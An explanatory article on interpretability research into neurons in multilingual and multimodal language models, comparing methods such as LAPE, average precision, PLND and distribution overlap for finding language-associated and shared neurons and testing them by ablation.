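# Neurons that mix languages, scripts and modalities in multilingual and multimodal models

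## Neurons, languages and what it means for a unit to mix them

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that handles many languages. Korean, French and Arabic text all pass through the same layers, and if the model also accepts pictures, they usually do too. Those layers contain neurons, small computing elements that each produce one number for every piece of the input. A model has hundreds of thousands or millions of them. Some are active mainly on one language, some on several, and some on things with no apparent connection, such as Korean prose and requests to web servers. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their output, want to know what these patterns mean and how switching such neurons off or forcing them on changes a model's output.

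### How text and pictures reach the same neurons

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are strings from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model uses one vocabulary for every language. The Tekken tokenizer, which the *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes, has a vocabulary of 131,072 entries and was trained on text in more than 100 languages.

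Languages do not get equal shares of those entries. *Tokka-Bench* (2026), which compares tokenizers, counted 1.3 tokens per English word and 1.7 per German word for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, but 7.5 per Hindi word for the much older GPT-2. Where the vocabulary covers a language badly, the tokenizer falls back on short fragments, often single bytes, the units in which computers store characters (*TokEval*, 2026). The Arabic letter ث takes two bytes, and in the small model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) it became two tokens, neither of them a letter. Many tokenizers also inherit GPT-2's rule that a word consists only of letters, which cuts words at every vowel sign in scripts such as Devanagari and Thai. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) measured 4.78 tokens per Nepali word with the rule and 1.58 without it. A neuron that seems to detect a language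 may therefore be detecting a script, or the fragments a tokenizer splits it into.

Pictures enter a language model by one of two routes. In Google's Gemma 3, a separate vision encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring patches leaves 256 vectors, and a linear map gives each one the same length as the vector of a text token (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The number of vectors can vary, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists maximum settings from 70 to 1,120 tokens per image. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) instead turns pictures into vocabulary entries. It replaces every block of 16 by 16 pixels with one of 131,072 codes, so an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens. On both routes, the language model's neurons have activations on pieces of a picture, as they do on pieces of a word.

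### The neuron and its activation

The model represents each token as a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. Each block adds its result to the vector rather than replacing it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and after the last layer the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token.

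In older models the feed-forward block computes

h = act(xW1)W2

where x is the token's vector as it enters the block, W1 is a matrix that maps it to a wider hidden layer, act is a simple nonlinear function, W2 maps the hidden layer back to the original width, and h is what the block adds to the stream. Most current models use a gated version instead. *Prox* (2026) names Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among them. It computes

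h = (act(xW1) * xW3)W2

where the star multiplies two lists entry by entry. The function act is usually SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and squeezes negative ones into a narrow band just below zero.

A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer. Neuron j takes two weighted sums of the token's vector, one with column j of W1 and one with column j of W3. It then adds row j of W2 to the residual stream, scaled by the product of the two branches. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) counts about 352,000 neurons under this definition in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and about 2.29 million in the 70-billion-parameter version.

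The neuron's activation could mean either the gate value act(xW1) or the product of the gate value and xW3. These can have opposite signs. If the gate value is 2 and xW3 is −3, the product is −6, so the neuron subtracts six times its output vector from the residual stream. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, stress that one gated neuron can therefore push in opposite directions in different contexts.

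Tang and colleagues call a neuron active when its gate value exceeds zero, and "activation" in research on language neurons usually means the gate value. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that gate values are positive about a quarter of the time, at rates that differ considerably between languages, while products are positive about half the time in every language. Counting positive values therefore separates languages by their gate values but hardly at all by their products, even though the rest of the network receives the product.

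*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual explanation for why single coordinates of the hidden layer might be meaningful. The activation function acts on each coordinate separately, which makes those coordinates special and may encourage meaningful properties to line up with them. The residual stream has no such preferred coordinates, because one could rotate all its vectors and adjust the weights to match without changing what the model computes.

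### Why unrelated inputs share a neuron

Often a neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Bricken and colleagues found one in their small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Newer models also have polysemantic neurons. *DUNE* (2026) describes one in the smallest Gemma 3 that responds to both web-page styling and conversational prose.

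One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in Korean. Under this hypothesis, each feature has a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons, and these directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature makes others appear faintly present.

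The smallest case that Elhage and colleagues analyse stores two features, x₁ and x₂, in a single number, h = x₁ − x₂. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is absent, h is 0.8, and a later layer can recover x₁ by keeping the positive part. If only x₂ is present, at 0.8, h is −0.8, and the layer can recover x₂ from the negative part. The scheme fails only when both features are present. If both are 0.8, for example, they cancel and h is zero.

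Sharing thus does more harm the more often the two features coincide. Two independent features that each appear on one token in a hundred appear together on one token in ten thousand. Korean text and HTTP requests coincide even less often, since a token hardly ever belongs to both. In the toy networks, features that never occurred together tended to interfere with each other, usually with opposite signs as in the example. Bricken and colleagues report another neuron that responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and remark that languages are natural candidates for sharing because they are essentially mutually exclusive.

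The essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two concepts. Superposition is a claim about the whole representation, and it is only one possible cause of polysemanticity, which is an observation about a neuron. Bricken and colleagues constructed a case of polysemanticity without superposition. Their example has four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next token, and one neuron that can only be on or off.

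If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires on both, even though A and B are unrelated. So a neuron that is active on both Korean and Japanese may reflect something the languages have in common, or it may combine them only because sharing a neuron lowers the loss.

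If the meaningful items are directions, one can look for them directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here a is the list of activations on one token, b is a constant, each d is a learned direction, and each f is the strength of the corresponding direction. Most of the strengths are zero on any given token. An SAE feature is one such direction together with its strength. Bricken and colleagues extracted 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons in the run they studied most closely. One feature responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. No single neuron in the layer matched it. "Unit" means either a neuron or an SAE feature.

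### Four things that "mixing" can mean

Papers use similar words for quite different findings.

- A unit can respond to one meaning in several languages. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, ranked the 768 coordinates of word vectors in multilingual BERT, an early multilingual model, by how much they differ between singular and plural words. The top 100 for Spanish and the top 100 for French had 70 in common, where chance would give 13. (These are coordinates of a layer's output, which the paper calls neurons, and not feed-forward neurons.)
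- It can respond to several languages as such, whatever the text is about. About a quarter of the neurons that Tang and colleagues selected for Chinese and Japanese belonged to both languages, probably because the two share many written characters.
- It can respond to one concept in words and in pictures, like the "Spider-Man" neuron that Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.
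- It can respond to unrelated contents, like the neuron for Korean, citations and web requests.

Telling these apart requires inputs that vary one thing at a time. If a unit tracks plural meaning, its activation should change when a sentence goes from singular to plural and stay the same when the sentence is translated. A unit that tracks French and Spanish themselves should do the reverse. Unrelated contents are harder to rule out, because one has to test inputs that one wouldn't expect to activate the unit. Tang and colleagues selected their neurons on Wikipedia text, a common choice. If Korean were among the languages, that procedure could list the Korean-and-web-requests neuron as a Korean neuron and miss everything else it responds to.

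The term "multimodal neuron" has the same weakness. It covers any neuron that responds to both images and text, whether those images and text share one concept or are unrelated.

### Active on a language, predictive of it, needed for it

The evidence that ties a neuron to a language also varies in strength. The easiest kind to gather is a record of how often, or how strongly, the neuron fires on text in each of several languages. LAPE, a score from Tang and colleagues, uses such records to identify neurons that are active mostly in one or two languages.

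A second researcher might instead train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the language or some grammatical property from the activations. If the probe succeeds, that shows the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Antverg and Belinkov compared three ways of ranking neurons and found that the ranking that worked best for probes was not the one whose neurons most influenced the model's predictions.

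To find out whether a model needs a neuron, one has to intervene on it. Ablation does this by replacing the neuron's activation while the model runs. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. When the gate is zero, its product with the other branch is also zero, so the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream. Mean ablation sets the activation to an average from other inputs, such as those in all the other languages. If a neuron's gate is normally far from zero, zero may be an unusual value for it, and part of the damage then comes from using that value. An average stays within the neuron's ordinary range, but the other branch still varies when the gate is held at an average, so the neuron continues to add something to the stream.

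The usual measure of damage is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification*, mean ablation of one set of English neurons in Llama 3.1 8B raised the negative log-likelihood of English Wikipedia text by 1.47, which multiplies the perplexity by about 4.3.

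Perplexity is measured per token, so comparing it between languages requires care. If an ablation lowers log-likelihood by one unit per Nepali word, perplexity rises by about 88% when the text averages 1.58 tokens per word, but by only 23% when it averages 4.78.

In practice, the neurons that fire most strongly for a language are not always the ones the model most needs for it. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, chose neurons for ablation in two ways. When they ranked neurons by an estimate of each one's effect on the model's loss, removing the "English" neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only 5 of 17 models. When they ranked neurons by how strongly each one fired, removing the "English" neurons had this result in 7 of the 9 models they tried.

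In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) found a starker gap in Llama 2 7B. Zeroing the neurons LAPE picked for Vietnamese did not lower accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test (0.372 before, 0.383 after). Zeroing neurons chosen by their estimated contribution to the output lowered Vietnamese accuracy to 0.223, but it also lowered English accuracy on another test from 0.458 to 0.352. Tang and colleagues had ablated LAPE neurons in the same model and seen perplexity rise mainly in the target language, so the conclusion also depends on whether one measures token prediction or test answers.

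Tang and colleagues call every neuron with a low LAPE score "language-specific", and many later papers do the same, which blurs these distinctions. It is safer to call a neuron "language-associated" if only a statistic has singled it out, and to reserve "language-specific" for a neuron whose ablation harms its own language much more than others. A shared neuron is one that contributes to processing two or more languages.

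## How language-associated neurons are found

To find language-associated neurons, researchers run text in several languages through a model, compute a score for every neuron and keep the neurons with extreme scores. The score can measure how often a neuron is active, how well its activation separates one language from the others, how much it changes its layer's output, or how far its activation values differ between languages. Different scores select quite different neurons in the same model, so a finding such as "English has few neurons of its own" may depend as much on the choice of score as on the model.

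### LAPE: how activity is spread over languages

Language activation probability entropy (LAPE) is the usual starting point. Tang and colleagues computed it from 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. For a given neuron, the activation rate p_k is the share of tokens in language k on which the gate value exceeds zero. Dividing each rate by the sum over all languages gives shares that add up to one:

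q_k = p_k / (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_l)

The score is the entropy of these shares:

LAPE = −(q_1 ln q_1 + q_2 ln q_2 + … + q_l ln q_l)

Entropy is low when one or two languages account for most of the sum. Three invented neurons, each tested on seven languages, show the range:

| Activation rates | LAPE (in nats, the unit for natural logarithms) |
|---|---|
| 70% in one language, 2% in the other six | 0.68 |
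| 60% in two languages, 2% in the other five | 1.03 |
| The same rate in all seven | 1.95 |

For the top row, the rates sum to 0.82, so the main language has a share of 0.70/0.82, or 0.854, and each of the other six has a share of 0.024. The main language contributes 0.135 to the entropy and the other six contribute 0.091 each, so most of the score comes from the languages in which the neuron rarely activates.

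The division also discards the overall level of activity. A neuron active on 7% of tokens in one language and 0.2% in six others scores 0.68 as well, although it rarely fires. Tang and colleagues therefore add a threshold at the 95th percentile of all activation rates. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the threshold is 0.515, so a neuron must be active on more than half the tokens of at least one language. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, reports similar thresholds of 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B. A threshold this high excludes any neuron that responds only to a rarer property of a language, such as a case ending that appears on one token in five.

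From the neurons that remain, the method takes those with the lowest scores, equal in number to about 1% of the model's neurons. It assigns each one to every language in which its rate exceeds the threshold. In Llama 2 70B this gave about 23,000 neurons:

| English | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 836 | 5,153 | 6,082 | 6,154 | 4,980 | 6,106 | 5,216 |

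The counts add up to about 34,500, so each selected neuron is assigned to an average of one and a half languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that LAPE treats a neuron shared by several languages as specific to each one. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses the same score but calls the selected neurons "language-associated".

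Other papers have changed the settings. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, tried cutoffs from 1% to 5% on 21 languages. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) took the lowest 5% for twelve languages, including Maltese, Georgian and Nepali.

Tang and colleagues also ran their ablation test on three alternatives to LAPE in Llama 2 7B, and none confined the damage to the target language as well as LAPE. A version that used average activation instead of activation rate spread the damage more widely, and ablating its Indonesian neurons also harmed Spanish. Selecting every neuron active on more than 95% of a language's tokens produced no clear pattern by language, presumably because many such neurons are active on nearly everything. Selecting the parameters that changed little during fine-tuning in one or two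 languages but a lot in the others did no better.

### Average precision: one language against the rest

In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) treated each neuron as a detector for one language. They collected 500 texts in each of six languages: English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. They averaged each neuron's output over the tokens in each text, which gave 3,000 numbers per neuron, one for each text. The texts came from two collections of translated sentences, so topics differed less between languages than they do on Wikipedia.

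To score a neuron for French, researchers rank all 3,000 texts by the neuron's average output, from highest to lowest. At each of the 500 French texts, they calculate what share of the texts so far are French. The mean of these shares is the average precision. It is 1 if all the French texts come first, about 0.17 if the order is random, and about 0.09 if all the French texts come last.

Neurons with the lowest average precision are also informative, because a neuron whose output is always lower on French than on any other text identifies French as well as one whose output is always higher. Kojima and colleagues therefore kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision and the 1,000 with the lowest. To test this choice, they fixed the Chinese neurons of the 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM at their median values for Chinese text and had the model generate text without a prompt. The model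 produced Chinese in 1% of the samples when they fixed only the top 1,000 neurons, and in 89% when they fixed only the bottom 1,000.

Average precision depends only on the order of the texts, with no threshold at zero, so a small but reliable difference between languages counts as much as a large one. It also penalizes neurons that respond to two languages. If a neuron responds equally strongly to Chinese and Japanese, half the texts at the top of its list are Japanese, and its average precision for Chinese is only about 0.5. LAPE can assign the same neuron to both languages. This may partly explain why Kojima and colleagues found an overlap below 5% for every pair of languages, whereas Tang and colleagues found about 25% for Chinese and Japanese, although they also studied different models.

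The two groups also counted different things as neurons. Kojima and colleagues' count for Llama 2 7B is 1,359,872, nearly four times that of Tang and colleagues, and equals the number of outputs of all linear maps in the model's attention and feed-forward blocks. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reused the method on feed-forward neurons alone, with 1,000 sentences each in English, Japanese, Dutch, Korean and Italian.

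### PLND: the effect on a layer's output

An active neuron may still do very little. Its output vector may be short, or the other branch of the gated block may be close to zero. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, therefore measured the neuron's effect on the output of its layer. Their method, parallel language-specific neuron detection (PLND), defines the importance of neuron N for a document c as

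Imp(N | c) = ‖output of the layer without N − output of the layer with N‖

where the bars stand for the length of the difference vector. For a feed-forward neuron this is easy to compute. Removing the neuron deletes one term from the block's output, namely the product of the two branches times the neuron's row of W2. If the product is −0.5 and the row has length 2, the change on that token has length 1, exactly as it would for a product of +0.5. One run of the model thus yields the importance of every feed-forward neuron at once, which is what "parallel" refers to. PLND also scores rows and columns of the attention matrices, with an approximation based on how much the attention weights would change.

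A neuron counts as specific to a language if its importance is at least a fixed value ε on every document in that language:

Imp(N | c) ≥ ε for all c in the corpus

This condition sets a minimum for the target language but no maximum for the others, so a neuron that is important on every text in every language satisfies it for every language.

Zhao and colleagues address this problem after selecting the neurons. They first removed the selected neurons, about 0.13% of the total, from Vicuna 7B, a chat model based on Llama 2. The model's average score for summarizing articles in four languages fell from 26.6 to 0.37, while removing the same number of random neurons did not change it. This comparison is weak evidence of specificity, because removing any set of consistently important neurons should do more damage than removing a random set.

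A better test is their ablation on mathematics problems in Mistral 7B. Removing all the selected neurons, except those in the attention blocks of the middle layers, lowered accuracy outside English by 8.0 points. When they spared the neurons a language shared with English, accuracy still fell by 6.1 points. English accuracy barely changed in either case. The neurons outside the English set therefore account for about three quarters of the drop, so the selection can't consist only of general-purpose neurons.

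In the middle layers, however, removing the selected neurons from Vicuna lowered reading accuracy by 15.9 points in English and 15.3 points in the other languages. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model solves tasks in English in those layers. But a selection rule without a maximum could produce the same result by including neurons that are necessary for every language. Le and Li avoid this ambiguity by defining a set of neurons as specific to a language only if ablating it harms performance in that language more than in the others.

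### Overlap of whole activation distributions

LAPE records only whether a gate value is above zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, from September 2026, uses the full range of values. For each neuron it collects gate values on 100,000 Wikipedia tokens per language, in the same seven languages that Tang and colleagues used, and sorts them into a histogram with 400 bins. It then compares every pair of languages k and k′ by their overlap coefficient:

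S[k, k′] = ∫ min(p_k(v), p_k′(v)) dv

Here p_k(v) is the density of gate value v in language k. The integral is the area that lies under both curves. It is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common.

Suppose, to invent a case with only three bins, that a neuron's gate values are distributed like this:

| | Below 0 | 0 to 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 10% | 20% | 70% |
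| Spanish | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Smaller of the two | 10% | 20% | 10% |

The overlap coefficient is the sum of the bottom row, 0.40.

Next, the method compares all 63 ways of splitting the seven languages into two groups. For each split, it finds the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other, then chooses the split where this overlap is smallest. The smaller group becomes the neuron's candidate set. The neuron qualifies if the largest overlap across the chosen split is at most τ, a threshold the paper sets at the 1st percentile of overlap values, which is about 0.40 in Llama 3.1 8B. For a neuron to qualify as French in that model, its values on French must therefore overlap by at most 0.40 with its values on each of the other six languages.

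Of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons, 2,972 qualified for a single language and 654 for a group such as Chinese and Japanese. Using 50 bins instead of 400 barely changed the selection, with a Jaccard similarity (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set) of 0.996. Three other measures of how much distributions differ in shape gave similarities of 0.92 to 0.99. Wasserstein distance, which also depends on how far apart the values are, gave only 0.47. It favoured neurons with a large variance, and the harm from its selection was less specific to the target languages.

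The selected neurons follow four patterns. In the familiar one, only the target language has positive values. In the second, only the target language has negative values. In the other two, all languages have values of the same sign, either positive or negative, but the target language's values are shifted. LAPE can detect only the familiar pattern. For example, a hypothetical neuron that is active on 2% of English tokens and 60% of tokens in each of six other languages has a LAPE score of 1.82, close to the maximum of 1.95. LAPE would miss it, although it separates English from the other languages very well.

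### English and negative activations

LAPE assigned 836 neurons to English in Llama 2 70B, about a sixth as many as the language with the next fewest. Tang and colleagues suggest that English needs fewer dedicated neurons because it is the model's dominant language.

In Llama 3.1 8B, LAPE assigns 61 neurons to English, while the distribution method assigns 188. About 70% of those 188 have a negative average gate value on English text. The average gate value across all 188 is 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other languages. Most of these "English" neurons are therefore quiet on English and active on the other languages, a pattern that LAPE misses.

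Mean-ablating these 188 English neurons, using their average activations on the other six languages, raised the loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47. Doing the same to LAPE's 61 neurons raised it by only 0.004. The contrast held in Llama 3.1 70B (1.49 against 0.23) and in the multilingual model Aya-23-8B (1.84 against 0.004).

Zeroing the 188 neurons, however, raised the English loss by only 0.011, because their values on English are already near zero. The experiment shows that the model predicts English badly when these neurons take values typical of other languages, but not that English depends on what they contribute. They may be better described as neurons that signal "not English".

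The result is partly consistent with that of Tang and colleagues. English still has the fewest neurons of the seven languages, with 264, if we include those that the distribution method assigns to groups of languages. But Vietnamese is close behind with 347, while under LAPE it has seven times as many as English. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, infer from the overlaps between their PLND sets that English has a predominant number of neurons. At present, the count for English depends more on the score used than on anything else.

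### Where the methods disagree

The distribution paper tests both its own method and LAPE on Llama 3.1 8B, so the two can be compared for each language. Its LAPE figures assign each neuron to only one language. The table gives the number of neurons and the rise in loss on the target language, with values for LAPE before the slash and values for the distribution method's single-language neurons after it.

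| Language | Neurons | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 / 188 | 0.004 / 1.466 | 0.004 / 0.011 |
| Chinese | 715 / 27 | 0.332 / 0.009 | 0.280 / 0.006 |
| French | 822 / 780 | 0.141 / 1.208 | 0.121 / 0.297 |
| Spanish | 619 / 616 | 0.075 / 1.843 | 0.066 / 0.165 |
| Vietnamese | 442 / 199 | 0.918 / 1.662 | 0.406 / 0.881 |
| Indonesian | 1,057 / 915 | 0.336 / 0.605 | 0.239 / 0.419 |
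| Japanese | 871 / 247 | 2.169 / 1.596 | 1.724 / 0.834 |

The paper's main result is that, under mean ablation, removing the neurons its distribution method finds does 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the target language as removing LAPE's, averaged over the seven languages. With zero ablation, the factor falls to about 2.4, and the average total damage per language is slightly lower than LAPE's (0.37 against 0.41). The distribution method still finds more effective neurons for most languages, but much of its lead depends on using mean ablation, which suits it.

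Mean ablation moves these neurons a long way, since they were chosen for having different values in different languages, but the size of the shift doesn't explain the damage. The paper also shifted random neurons in the same layers by an equally large amount, measured in standard deviations. This raised the loss by 0.013 on average, against 1.20 for the selected neurons.

Chinese is the exception. The method assigns 376 of its 403 Chinese neurons to groups, mostly with Japanese, and the remaining 27 have almost no effect.

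The two selections have only 989 neurons in common, a Jaccard similarity of 0.15. Mean ablation of these shared neurons harmed the target language about 203 times as much as the others, compared with 75 times for neurons that only the distribution method selected and 5 times for those that only LAPE selected. Agreement between the methods is a useful sign that a neuron matters specifically to one language, but most of the neurons LAPE selected were not selected by the distribution method.

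The results also depend on which value is used to score the neurons. In the paper, selecting neurons by the product of the two branches instead of the gate value, while still ablating the gate, reduced LAPE's selectivity from 22.8 to 4.5 and the distribution method's from 273.7 to 193.9. LAPE's selectivity fell proportionally more because the share of positive products hardly differs between languages.

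In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) replaced the zero threshold with a 90th percentile, ranked neurons by how often they exceed it in a given language, and selected the highest-ranked. The formula as printed uses each neuron's own 90th percentile in that language, which would give every neuron a score of 10%. But the accompanying text refers to the "overall activation distribution", so the threshold was probably common to many neurons.

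The neurons that this rule selected in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo had little overlap with LAPE's. This is expected if the rule works as the text describes, because a neuron that is strongly active in every language ranks near the top for all of them, while LAPE excludes it. Mondal and colleagues set the Chinese neurons of Llama 3.1 to average values while the model answered Chinese reading questions. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 56% to 10% with LAPE's neurons and rose to 61% with the other set.

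### Why the choice of languages changes the result

LAPE, average precision and distribution overlap all compare a language with whichever others the researchers included. The invented neuron is active on 60% of tokens in two languages, say Chinese and Japanese, and on 2% in each of five others. When the comparison includes both Chinese and Japanese, its LAPE score is 1.03 and it counts as a neuron for both. When Japanese is left out, the same neuron in the unchanged model scores 0.64 and looks like a neuron for Chinese alone.

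The same thing happens with real languages. Gurgurov and colleagues assigned roughly 380 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to Swedish, and 290 of these were also assigned to Danish. Had they left out Danish, many of those neurons might have seemed specific to Swedish, unless they were also assigned to Norwegian or another related language. Similarly, the distribution method compared English with six languages, none of them Germanic, so some of its English neurons might separate Germanic languages from the rest.

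Adding languages can change how neurons rank even if the neurons hardly respond to those languages. The neuron that is active on 70% of tokens in one language and 2% elsewhere scores 0.68 among seven languages but 1.74 among 21, because fourteen more small shares enter the sum. A neuron active on 60% of tokens in two languages and 0.2% elsewhere goes only from 0.75 to 0.90. The one-language neuron therefore ranks as more specific than the two-language neuron among seven languages, but less specific among 21. For average precision, each added language brings more texts that should rank below those in the target language, which lowers the score for a random order.

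Counts per language are also limited because LAPE keeps a fixed percentage of neurons, so each language's count depends on which other languages are included. In the 21-language selection of Gurgurov and colleagues, Tibetan had 1,492 neurons, Hindi 781 and Chinese 681. These counts show how distinctive each language's activation pattern is within that group. Kojima and colleagues selected 2,000 neurons for every language, so their counts don't show how languages differ.

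Mondal and colleagues proposed their percentile rule partly to avoid this dependence. They also ran LAPE on two sets of languages, the seven from Tang and colleagues and a set of ten made up of English and nine South Asian languages. A rule that looks at one language at a time gives the same result whatever the other languages are, but it cannot distinguish a neuron for Hindi from a neuron for text in general. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) also tried such a rule, keeping every neuron whose activation stays above zero throughout every sentence of a language. It obtained large sets that overlapped heavily between languages, and used LAPE to find the language-specific neurons.

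A high neuron count under a relative score does not imply that the model handles the language well. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) applied LAPE to ParsBERT, a model built for Persian. Japanese neurons dominated almost every layer, while English, French, German and Turkish had very few or none. The paper takes this to mean that ParsBERT has many neurons specialized for Japanese. It seems at least as likely that Japanese text produces unusual activations because the model probably saw little of it in training, and that LAPE detects this difference.

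## Neurons shared between languages

Research on shared neurons began with encoder models such as multilingual BERT, which turn text into vectors but do not generate a continuation. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022), Stańczak and colleagues probed such models for the neurons that carry grammatical properties in each language. Kojima and colleagues list the paper among several that found neurons active across languages, for both syntax and facts. Antverg and Belinkov similarly found overlap between Spanish and French in the neurons for singular and plural.

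These studies tested whether a neuron carries the same property in two languages. Researchers studying text-generating models have mostly asked the much narrower question of whether a selection method picks the same neuron for two languages. A neuron that tracks plural nouns equally in seven languages has close to the maximum LAPE score, so LAPE never selects it. The overlap between the Chinese and Japanese selections therefore leaves out neurons that are equally active in all seven languages, so a small overlap doesn't mean that a model processes its languages separately.

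### How much overlap chance would produce

The two best-known figures for overlap look incompatible. Tang and colleagues found that Chinese and Japanese shared about 25% of the neurons LAPE selected for them in Llama 2. Kojima and colleagues found an overlap of less than 5% for every pair of languages in the smallest XGLM, a multilingual model with 564 million parameters. In that model, Chinese and Japanese shared 27 of 2,000 neurons, or 1.4%.

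Part of the difference comes from Kojima and colleagues' score, average precision. Neurons that respond to two languages get lower scores than neurons that respond to only one, which keeps them out of the top 1,000. The effect is much smaller in the bottom 1,000. With 500 texts in each of six languages, a neuron whose output is lowest on Chinese alone has an average precision of 0.088 for Chinese. If its output is equally low on Japanese, the value rises only to 0.095, still far below the 0.17 expected from a random order.

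The overlap counts can also include neurons that separate two languages. Each language's 2,000 neurons combine its top and bottom lists. A neuron with high output on French and low output on Chinese can be in the French top list and the Chinese bottom list, so it counts as shared. This may be why French and Chinese have the largest overlap in the smallest XGLM, with 93 neurons.

To judge such counts, one needs to know what chance would produce. The smallest XGLM has 221,184 neurons by Kojima and colleagues' definition. Two independent random sets of 2,000 would share

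2,000 × 2,000 / 221,184 ≈ 18

neurons, give or take about 4. The observed overlaps range from 21 to 93 and average 46, about two and a half times the chance level. An overlap of "less than 5%" can thus be well above chance.

This calculation assumes that the selected neurons are spread evenly over the model. If they concentrate in the same few layers, chance overlap rises because the two sets draw from a smaller pool. In the extreme case, if both sets lay entirely in the same 6 of the 24 layers, chance would produce 72 shared neurons. Kojima and colleagues fitted curves to the layer distributions, and a rough calculation from these curves gives a chance level between 20 and 30. The overlaps for French and Japanese (21), Spanish and Chinese (22), and Chinese and Japanese (27) may therefore be due to chance.

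Chance contributes almost nothing to the 25% in Llama 2. In the 70-billion-parameter version, LAPE assigns 5,153 neurons to Chinese and 5,216 to Japanese, out of 2.29 million. Random sets of that size would share about 12. If the random sets must also match the real ones layer by layer, the figure rises to about 61, mainly because the second layer alone contains 886 of the Chinese neurons and 1,184 of the Japanese ones. A quarter of either set is about 1,300. (Tang and colleagues do not state which size of Llama 2 their 25% refers to.)

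For LAPE, though, a 25% overlap is not exceptional. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the method makes 33,691 assignments of neurons to languages other than English, but these involve at most 23,000 different neurons. The 15 pairs of languages must therefore share more than 700 neurons on average, about 13% of a typical language's set. If the 25% holds for this model, Chinese and Japanese share at most about twice as many neurons as the average pair.

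### Neurons that belong to a group of languages

A method can also look for shared neurons directly, instead of selecting neurons for each language and then comparing the lists. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* does so, since its method can assign a neuron to a group of two or three languages. The most common groups in Llama 3.1 8B are these:

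| Group | Neurons | Share of each language's selected neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese | 232 | 57.6% of Chinese |
| French, Spanish | 129 | 13.2% of French, 15.4% of Spanish |
| Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese | 78 | 19.4% of Chinese |
| Indonesian, Vietnamese | 26 | 2.6% of Indonesian, 7.5% of Vietnamese |

Of the neurons that the method associates with Chinese, 93.3% belong to a group, and Chinese is the only language for which a single group accounts for the majority.

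Mean-ablating the 232 Chinese–Japanese neurons raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese, which multiplies perplexity by about 3.5 and 2.5. On a separate collection of translated sentences, the increases were 1.12 and 0.89. Ablating the 27 neurons selected for Chinese alone had almost no effect. Most of the neurons that matter for Chinese also distinguish Japanese from the other five languages, so a search limited to neurons exclusive to Chinese would miss them.

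The ablation is stronger evidence of sharing than an overlap between two lists, because it harms performance in both languages. But the 232 neurons were ablated together, so some might matter mostly for Chinese and others mostly for Japanese. Only ablating smaller subsets could rule this out.

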